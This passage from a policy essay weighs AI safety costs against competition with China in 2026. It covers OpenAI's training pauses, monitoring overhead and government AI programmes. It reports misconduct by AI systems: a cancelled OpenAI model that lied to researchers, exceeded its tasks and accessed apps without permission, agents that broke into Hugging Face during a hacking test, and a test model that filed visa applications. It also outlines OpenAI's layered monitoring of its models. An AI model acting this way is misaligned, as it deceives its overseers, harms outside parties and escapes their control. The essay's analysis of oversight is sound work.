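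The DeepSeek score illustrates leakage. After Moonshot's cuts, Kimi is no longer the best of these open models at hacking, and a criminal can download DeepSeek's instead. Kimi's score fell by 9.5 points, but the best score available to that criminal fell by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts, the two companies together would have lowered that best score more than either could alone.

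Removing training data is also a less effective safeguard for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone who has the weights can train the model on the removed material. That takes money and skill, so removing the data probably hinders amateurs more than governments or well-funded gangs.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

For OpenAI, the main drawback of safety precautions was delay. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company slowed its work on Astra and expanded testing.

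Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what this had involved. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra experiments were waiting for more secure computers, and the company moved safety research to those computers first.

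GPT-6 Astra nevertheless came out in early September. Even if it had been ready on the day of the August announcement, the extra safety work delayed it by less than five weeks.

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but held it back after it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

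Persistence illustrates the tradeoff between safety and performance, because it makes an agent both more useful and more likely to look for a way around a restriction. But part of what OpenAI gave up had little commercial value, since few businesses want an assistant that lies about its work or opens accounts it has no permission to use.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it was at least as capable as the cancelled model, customers waited between a few days and two months for the improvement. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

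In the meantime, OpenAI had begun a second pause, which stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described the decision as a competitive disadvantage.

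One sign of that cost appeared in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on the coding test that Moonshot used. GPT-6.1 was meant to improve on Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the cancelled model would have beaten Kimi.

The United States as a whole lost less than OpenAI did. Anthropic's model still led on that test, and an Anthropic model also set the 93-day gap on Raschka's measure. OpenAI's pauses therefore mainly helped other American companies. A rule that delayed every American laboratory by two weeks would keep the companies' positions relative to one another the same, but it could shrink the country's lead over China by two weeks.

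This difference helps explain why a company might ask for rules that its government resists. OpenAI argues that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone, whereas common rules would let every lab take time for safety and know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI's policy already lets it relax its safeguards if rivals do, but in April 2025 the company promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

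### The cost of watching a model

OpenAI has put a number on one continuing expense. It now monitors its advanced models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, in several stages:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a word or piece of a word.
2. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
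3. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it) that it monitors. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), Aminu Abdullahi compares this to spending a fifth of a computing cluster on policing other models. That is too high even for a cluster that does only monitored work. If the work takes 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total.

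Monitoring could take up far less than 20% of the company's total computing budget. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored inference makes up a tenth of the total, the overhead is 2%, the same as Alexander's figure for all safety rules. If it makes up half, the overhead is 10%, which would mean a delay of 15 to 30 days by the conversion used earlier.

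A spokesperson said that this expense belonged to internal research and that customers would not pay for it. OpenAI then extended monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its safety report on the model. GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the same report. The company may have to spend more on each new model to detect the same proportion of bad behaviour, although it expects AI to take over most security work, which could lower the cost.

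Monitoring costs more when chips are scarce, because the chips it uses could otherwise serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power in September 2026 that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

### The price of an accident

Much of OpenAI's delay followed an accident, so it resulted partly from having too little safety beforehand. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed its projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI said the new security standards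 brought "great cost and delays".

The break-in was only partly responsible for this. The danger posed by Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, was a separate reason for the August pause. Better precautions might have prevented the break-in, but a laboratory that builds a model with dangerous skills has to take extra care with it even if nothing has gone wrong.

Still, the episode shows how precautions can save time. Suppose a precaution slows a laboratory by 1%, or 3.65 days a year, and an accident would force it to stop for 14 days. The precaution saves time overall if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by more than 26 percentage points. If an accident would stop work for 60 days, a reduction of about 6 points is enough. A laboratory that cared only about speed would therefore take some precautions, but it would ignore the damage to Hugging Face and anyone else its agents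 attacked.

AI companies also face legal and political pressure. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Earlier, in August, just over a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, according to TechSpot.

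These reactions partly support an argument Alexander made a year earlier. He warned that governments overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that even a small AI accident could cause a panic. He thought modest rules that halved the chance of such an accident and added 1% to training costs would probably be worth it for the industry itself. The response to the July break-in was milder than the panic he described, and OpenAI stopped its own training.

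An accident at one company can also harm its competitors. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, so a government that investigates OpenAI has reason to look at them too. This risk gives a careful laboratory an interest in rules that also bind careless ones.

### Rules for laboratories and rules for users

The bills that Alexander considers cheap to comply with apply to a handful of very large companies. A $25 million testing programme is a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion model, but half the cost of a $50 million one. The same rule would seriously burden small developers if it also covered them.

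He is more worried about rules for organisations that use AI. He says Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. They must also tell the people affected and let them appeal. He fears that small organisations would avoid AI and that China, which he expects to compete mainly on practical uses, would benefit.

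Alexander doesn't estimate this cost, but it could be large. In a hypothetical case where 50,000 organisations each spend $10,000 a year on assessments, the total is $500 million, 20 times his allowance for testing at a frontier laboratory. The rule would add 0.2% to the AI costs of a hospital group that spends $5 million a year on AI, and 50% to those of a clinic that spends $20,000.

The cost depends heavily on how the rule is designed. If those organisations all choose from the same 200 tools, a government could test each tool once for $100,000, or $20 million in total. A hospital would still need to check that a tool works on its own patients, who may be older or sicker than the people in the test, but that takes less work than a full assessment.

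A country that mostly uses AI built elsewhere has no frontier laboratories to slow down, so these rules are the main burden that safety places on it. It has more to gain from making its checks cheap than from copying rules written for developers such as OpenAI.

### Public support for going slower

Polls find broad support for caution, at least in general terms. The Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues collect several results, some of them from the institute's own polling:

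| Position | Share who agree | Source of the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% of Americans | Future of Life Institute |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction | 43% | YouGov, 2023 |
| Support the six-month pause in AI development that the institute proposed in 2023 | About 60% | Future of Life Institute |

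The institute campaigns for the policies covered in two of these polls, which is a reason for caution about their results. However, Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the 64% figure.

More people supported a pause than worried about extinction. The samples may differ, but the gap suggests that many supporters were worried about other dangers, such as lost jobs or fraud. A government that justified a pause only by the risk of extinction might lose some of these supporters.

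The wording of the statement in the first row also makes it easy to agree with. Few people would want an unsafe superintelligence, and the statement mentions neither drawbacks nor China. Some of the 64% may imagine that every country would wait. Others may want the United States to wait even if China does not. A government considering slowing down alone needs to know how many people are in the second group.

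Opponents of a moratorium describe it differently. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A poll that used this phrase would probably find much less support, but it would be just as one-sided, since it would leave out the danger a moratorium is meant to prevent.

Support for waiting would fall from 64% to 50%, and lose its majority, if 14 of every 64 supporters changed their minds on hearing that China would gain. To test how many would, a pollster could ask one random half of a sample about a delay that every country observes, and the other half about a delay that lets China catch up by three months. Both halves should hear the same estimate of how much the delay lowers the risk. The difference between their answers would show how much the prospect of China catching up reduces support.

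### Trust and the use of AI

Supporters of safety spending often add that people will use AI more if they trust it. On that view, safety work pays for itself through faster adoption, and a company loses customers after an accident.

The 2026 incidents give this idea little support so far. In September, OpenAI closed its most expensive subscription to new customers because it had more customers than its computers could serve. This was about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and former researchers were warning publicly about the company's technology.

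But people who pay $200 a month for a chatbot are unusually keen on AI, and most of them bear little of the risk that its agents will attack somebody else's computers. A hospital, by contrast, has to answer to patients, insurers and courts if a tool fails, and it loses little by keeping its old procedures for another year. An accident involving medical records would probably slow adoption in hospitals more than a break-in at a software platform would.

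Surveys that find more trust among people who use AI would not show that trust increases adoption, because using a tool that works well can create trust. Some people also use AI without trusting it, because their employer expects them to. A government could test whether safety work speeds up adoption by listing an AI tool as certified in the catalogues of some randomly chosen hospitals before others, then comparing how many hospitals in each group buy it.

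## Governments that promote AI and fund safety together

The case for pairing growth with safety assumes that governments will do both. By the end of 2026, enough governments had tried to do both that we can compare them. Useful points of comparison are what each government promotes, what safety work it funds, who can delay or block an AI system, whether other countries get the results of the safety work, and what happened when growth and safety conflicted.

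| | Main things it promotes | Who can delay or block an AI system | A clash between the two aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Data centres, exports, lighter rules | The developer; federal reviews are voluntary | A 2026 order ruled out compulsory review of new models |
| United Kingdom | Public computing power, AI in public services | The developer, plus existing regulators for some uses | The government postponed a law on powerful models |
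| South Korea | Home-built models, industrial use | The science ministry, if a company breaks the law | The ministry suspended fines for at least a year |
| China | Use across the economy and government | The internet regulator, before a public launch | Officials softened their 2023 draft rules |
| European Union | Computing centres, industrial use | The Commission for the strongest models, national authorities for risky uses | Lawmakers agreed to postpone rules for risky uses |
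| India | Cheap computing power, home-built models | Existing regulators, for some uses | The government withdrew a permission rule after two weeks |

In all six cases, the safety measure gave way. But these clashes drew public attention, and a ministry that quietly drops a risky project attracts less.

### The United States tests models but cannot hold them back

In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan came out on 23 July 2025 with more than 100 instructions to federal agencies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Trump issued three executive orders alongside it to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI, and require agencies to buy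 only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral.

The plan's safety measures consist largely of testing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test their most advanced models for national security risks. The centre would also check Chinese models for censorship and official talking points. The law firm Steptoe notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the testing provisions but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

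CAISI had little money for this work. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. In *NIST Budget Update*, from June 2026, Gates and Szakal put the centre's budget at $11 million and presented a request to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

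NIST gives two reasons for the budget increase. The first is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate foreign competitors. The second is to lead testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Only part of the larger budget would therefore go to safety work.

The centre also lost much of its leadership and stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer released the reports.

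Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. In June, a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make it independent.

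When CAISI stops publishing its test results, other countries no longer benefit from them. The American government can still learn about risks from unpublished results, but a laboratory in another country or a hospital choosing which model to buy cannot.

### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, sets out how it works:

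1. The government develops a classified test of hacking skills, and companies may use it to assess their models.
2. Models with advanced skills count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer can choose to give the government early access to such a model.
4. Trusted partners use the model to strengthen their defences before the public release.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a 30-day review window in which the government can neither approve nor block a launch. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of AI models.

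Giving defenders early access to closed models could still improve safety without slowing developers much. Barry's comparison suggests that open-weight models match the hacking skills of the best closed models after six or seven months. If defenders get a closed model 30 days before its release, they have seven or eight months to repair the flaws it finds before anyone can download an equally skilled model.

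The arrangement is weaker when testers find a problem that can't be fixed by patching other people's software, such as a model that deceives its makers. The developer then decides whether to delay the release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, but a less careful company could release such a model without breaking any federal rule on model releases.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put leading models through the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are because the government has kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details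 might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies increased pressure for stronger action. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

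On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments as layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December on dates for putting the commitments into effect.

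| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
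| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's layers give each group someone to check its work, because a company's engineers may overlook a flaw in their own controls, its internal team may hesitate to contradict colleagues, and an outside auditor's warning may never reach the directors.

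The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump calls it "morally binding". By November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. Companies choose their own auditors and write the minimum standards themselves, and the standards are due a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. A company could meet every deadline and still release several models during a two-year audit. Companies have promised to fix the problems that auditors find, but Mascellino's account mentions no promise to delay a model's release until those problems are fixed.

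Officials think company law will supply some of the missing enforcement. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's AI task force, told Axios that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which protects investors. If an auditor warned the directors and the company then told investors that its controls worked, the investors could sue. This could be a strong incentive for Google, whose shares trade publicly. It would probably be weaker for OpenAI, which has delayed its public share sale and publishes less about itself. Investors also care about an accident mainly if it costs the company money, so securities law does little to protect outsiders whose losses the company never has to pay for.

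Trump announced the AI safety accord with tech executives while backing rapid data centre expansion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Companies need government permits for data centres, so he could have sought stronger commitments in exchange, for example by making a permit depend on an auditor's finished report. The accord contains no such exchange, and a company that breaks its promises can keep building.

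The signatories saw the result differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said companies were now taking responsibility. The accord mentions that future laws might make its measures compulsory.

### The task force and the states

Any such law would probably start with the government's new Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out the government's approach (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

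The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. However, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It has to rely on persuasion or on agencies with legal powers.

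The administration is also divided. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. Michael is also responsible for building the system companies will use to report incidents. Kupor said that everyone in the administration agrees with the president that "we need to win".

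State governments have been more willing to make safety compulsory, as the California and New York bills discussed earlier show. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what his administration calls a costly mixture of state rules. In March 2026, he proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal by July. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow than fifty state ones. But if Congress overrides state laws before passing its own safety rules, the accord's voluntary promises will replace legal duties.

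### The United Kingdom pays for a stronger tester

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The government then allocated £2 billion to carry out the plan between 2026/27 and 2029/30, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The rest supports a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research, a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and other projects. Highways Magazine also reports a planned fund to help public services adopt AI.

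The institute studies what advanced models can do and develops ways to make them safer. It is far better funded than its American counterpart, even though most leading laboratories are American. Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a 9% cut followed by flat funding. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in the final year will buy what about £57 million buys in the first of those four years.

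The institute's work shows how a government can use one safety programme for both aims. Its £5 million Challenge Fund gives grants of up to £200,000 for research into AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. The government expects this research to increase public confidence and therefore adoption, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Ministers have not shown that it does, and the experience of 2026 gave the idea little support. But research on protecting hospitals or power stations is worth having even if it does not persuade anyone to use AI.

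Other countries benefit directly. In 2024, the institute released its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. A government with few specialists can run tests with it instead of writing its own software, and a developer abroad can test a model with it before release.

Like CAISI, the British institute cannot block a release, and companies give it access voluntarily. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it postponed the bill after taking office. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

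A law would give Britain limited control over American models. If it required a two-month test before a model's release in Britain, the developer could release the model everywhere else first. British users would wait, while criminals elsewhere would get the model on the original date. The institute may have more influence by giving a developer useful results early enough to change the model for every country. That depends on developers wanting its help, and they may want it less if they are rushing to keep up with a rival.

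### South Korea puts both aims in one law

South Korea's main AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both developing AI and establishing trust in it. One part directs the government to support research, training data, data centres and small companies. Another part sets duties for companies and gives the national AI safety institute a legal basis.

The safety duties depend on the system:

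- Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and must label what it produces.
- Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medical care, hiring or lending, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as possible and provide human oversight.
- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must look for risks, reduce them and set up a system for responding to accidents.

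A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Suppose a new design gets 2.5 times as much ability from each operation, as Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as an older design trained with 10²⁶, yet it would fall below the threshold. The government needs to lower the threshold regularly or add a test of what the model can do.

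Unlike CAISI and the British institute, the science ministry has legal authority to investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is a trivial amount for a large developer, which would comply mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

The fine is also on hold. Korean start-ups complained that they had too little time to prepare, and the ministry announced that for at least a year it would generally advise companies instead of punishing them. Nobody will know before 2027 how strictly the ministry plans to enforce the law.

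Meanwhile, growth policy has moved faster than safety policy. The government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. It has also run a competition that gives Korean companies computing power to build national models. The ministry already decides which companies get this support, so it could make safety tests a condition. That would have a larger effect than a $20,000 fine, because a company could lose chips worth many millions of dollars.

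### China checks services before they open

In August 2025, China's central government launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A state-backed fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) invests in the AI industry. Most of this concerns AI adoption, which fits Chan's account of what Chinese policymakers want.

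China also has the strongest power to stop a product. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens the service to the Chinese public. A technical standard issued in 2024 describes the tests:

1. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 types of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
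2. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The third test protects usefulness. Without it, a company could pass by making a model that refuses almost everything.

Many of the 31 risks have little to do with catastrophic accidents. The first group concerns political content, and others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The standard's introduction advises companies to watch for dangers such as AI that copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but the tests do not measure them. A separate voluntary safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses misuse and loss of control in more detail.

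China has promoted AI quickly while requiring approval for AI services offered to the public. Its checks don't show that a government can do this while testing thoroughly for the dangers that worry people who want to slow frontier development, because such tests take longer and need more expertise than checking answers to 2,000 questions.

The checks also give little protection to people in other countries. The 2023 rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, and once a company has released a model's weights, no regulator can recall them. Foreign users benefit mainly from companies' own choices, such as Moonshot's removal of material on cyberattacks.

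Growth concerns weakened the 2023 rules before they took effect. An April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, which no company that trains on internet text could honestly do. In the final July version, regulators only asked companies to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The rules also exempted research and products not open to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train and use a dangerous model internally without this approval.

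### The European Union began with rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before it had a large programme to promote AI. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as medical devices, hiring and credit decisions. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have also had to test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold.

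In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general models. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, about 150,000 times South Korea's maximum fine.

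Because the law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, it can affect models built elsewhere. Most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has written a risk assessment for Europe can reuse it everywhere, so other countries may benefit without passing a law of their own.

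In 2024, a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of complex regulation. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That July, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

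They got part of what they wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Rules for systems that screen job applicants or borrowers moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready.

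The duties for the most capable models stayed in force, so Europe relaxed rules that affect many organisations that use AI and kept those that affect a few developers. That fits Alexander's greater worry about rules on AI users. It fits less well with which risks Europe can reduce, because Europe can do little about how an American laboratory trains its models but a great deal to stop a bad hiring tool from rejecting qualified people. Older laws on medical devices and discrimination still apply, so the delay does not leave these uses unregulated.

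### What India can buy with a safety budget

India has its own AI companies, but its people and businesses depend heavily on models from the United States and China. In March 2024, its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). The largest part pays for computing power, which researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices. Other parts support Indian models, data, training and new companies.

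The programme's "Safe and Trusted AI" part has a budget of 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. If thoroughly testing one tool costs $100,000, as in an earlier example, this would pay for about 25 tests over five years.

India briefly tried a stronger measure. On 1 March 2024, the technology ministry told large online platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected that this would stop product launches. Two weeks later, the ministry withdrew the instruction and asked for labels and warnings instead. Guidelines from November 2025 continue this approach and rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a national safety institute.

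A country in India's position cannot make American or Chinese laboratories train their models more carefully. Apart from general defences such as vaccines and disease monitoring, its safety money is best spent on finding dangers that foreign developers are likely to miss. For example, a model may give sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Telugu, and an American laboratory has less reason to check the Telugu. In 2025, safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Malay and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were slightly weaker on average outside English. A country can find such problems by giving local doctors and speakers of the language access to the model, which costs much less than building one.

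A large customer can also use its test results to get developers to improve their products. If Indian hospitals all require a tool to pass the same test in their patients' languages, the developer has a reason to improve the tool, and patients in other countries who speak those languages benefit too. A single clinic doesn't have this influence, but smaller countries could gain it by combining their orders.

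Singapore, which has far fewer customers to offer, relies more on cooperation. It helped lead the tests in ten languages and hosted the meeting that produced the first Singapore Consensus. By September 2026, it had proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. A small state can gain a lot from such work because its share of the cost is low and it would benefit if larger countries became more careful.

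At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the U.S. delegation promoted American AI exports and "real AI sovereignty" and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). American exports could give India better tools sooner. But a country that runs an American model on its own computers still needs to know how the model behaves under pressure, and a government that wants to sell the model is a poor substitute for an independent tester. Buyers could ask for contracts that require test reports and notice of serious incidents.

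### Public safety budgets beside AI spending

The table compares governments' safety budgets with the money they have announced to promote AI. The comparisons are rough because the programmes cover different periods and kinds of work.

| Safety spending | Period | Amount | AI promotion for comparison | Safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | 2026 fiscal year | $10 million | $5 billion pledged in July 2026 for AI in government-backed research | 0.2% |
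| US testing centre, as requested | 2027 fiscal year | $28 million | The same pledge | 0.6% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | £2 billion AI plan, which includes the institute | 12% |
| India's Safe and Trusted AI programme | Five years from 2024 | 20.46 crore rupees | 10,372 crore rupee mission, which includes the programme | 0.2% |
| EU tender for help with testing the strongest models | 2025 | About €9 million | €20 billion planned for very large computing centres | 0.05% |

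*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) is the source for the American pledge. If the government spreads the money over five years, the testing centre's 2026 budget is 1% of one year's spending, compared with 0.2% of the full pledge. Britain's main research funder will spend £1.6 billion on AI over the same four years, according to the UK government. If none of that overlaps with the £2 billion plan, including it lowers the institute's share from 12% to about 7%.

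The budgets leave out the cost of following safety rules. China, South Korea and the European Union make companies pay for much of their own testing, so their public spending understates the safety work their policies produce. The American figure also leaves out AI safety research at universities and other agencies.

Even allowing generously for these gaps, public safety spending is small. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, a rate that equals the American testing centre's annual budget about every eight minutes. Shulman and Thornley's package allows $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance, which is 100 times the centre's budget. Jones's suggestion of 1% of GDP is about 31,000 times that budget.

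Governments do not need to match what companies spend. If the four companies put only 1% of their planned spending into safety, that would be $6.5 billion, far more than any public institute receives. Public money is most useful for work that companies have little reason to do, or that outsiders would not trust them to do. This includes checking a company's claims about its own model, testing for harm to people who are not its customers, and publishing results that might embarrass it.

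This work requires enough specialists to understand the newest models. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computers and support, a budget of $10 million pays for 20. Suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and testing each model thoroughly takes four people ten weeks. The centre then needs 800 working weeks a year. Twenty people working 46 weeks each provide 920, which leaves little time for research, foreign models or the extra work when a review uncovers something serious. The requested $28 million would pay for 56 people, or about 2,600 working weeks.

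## The 2026 dispute over slowing down while China continues

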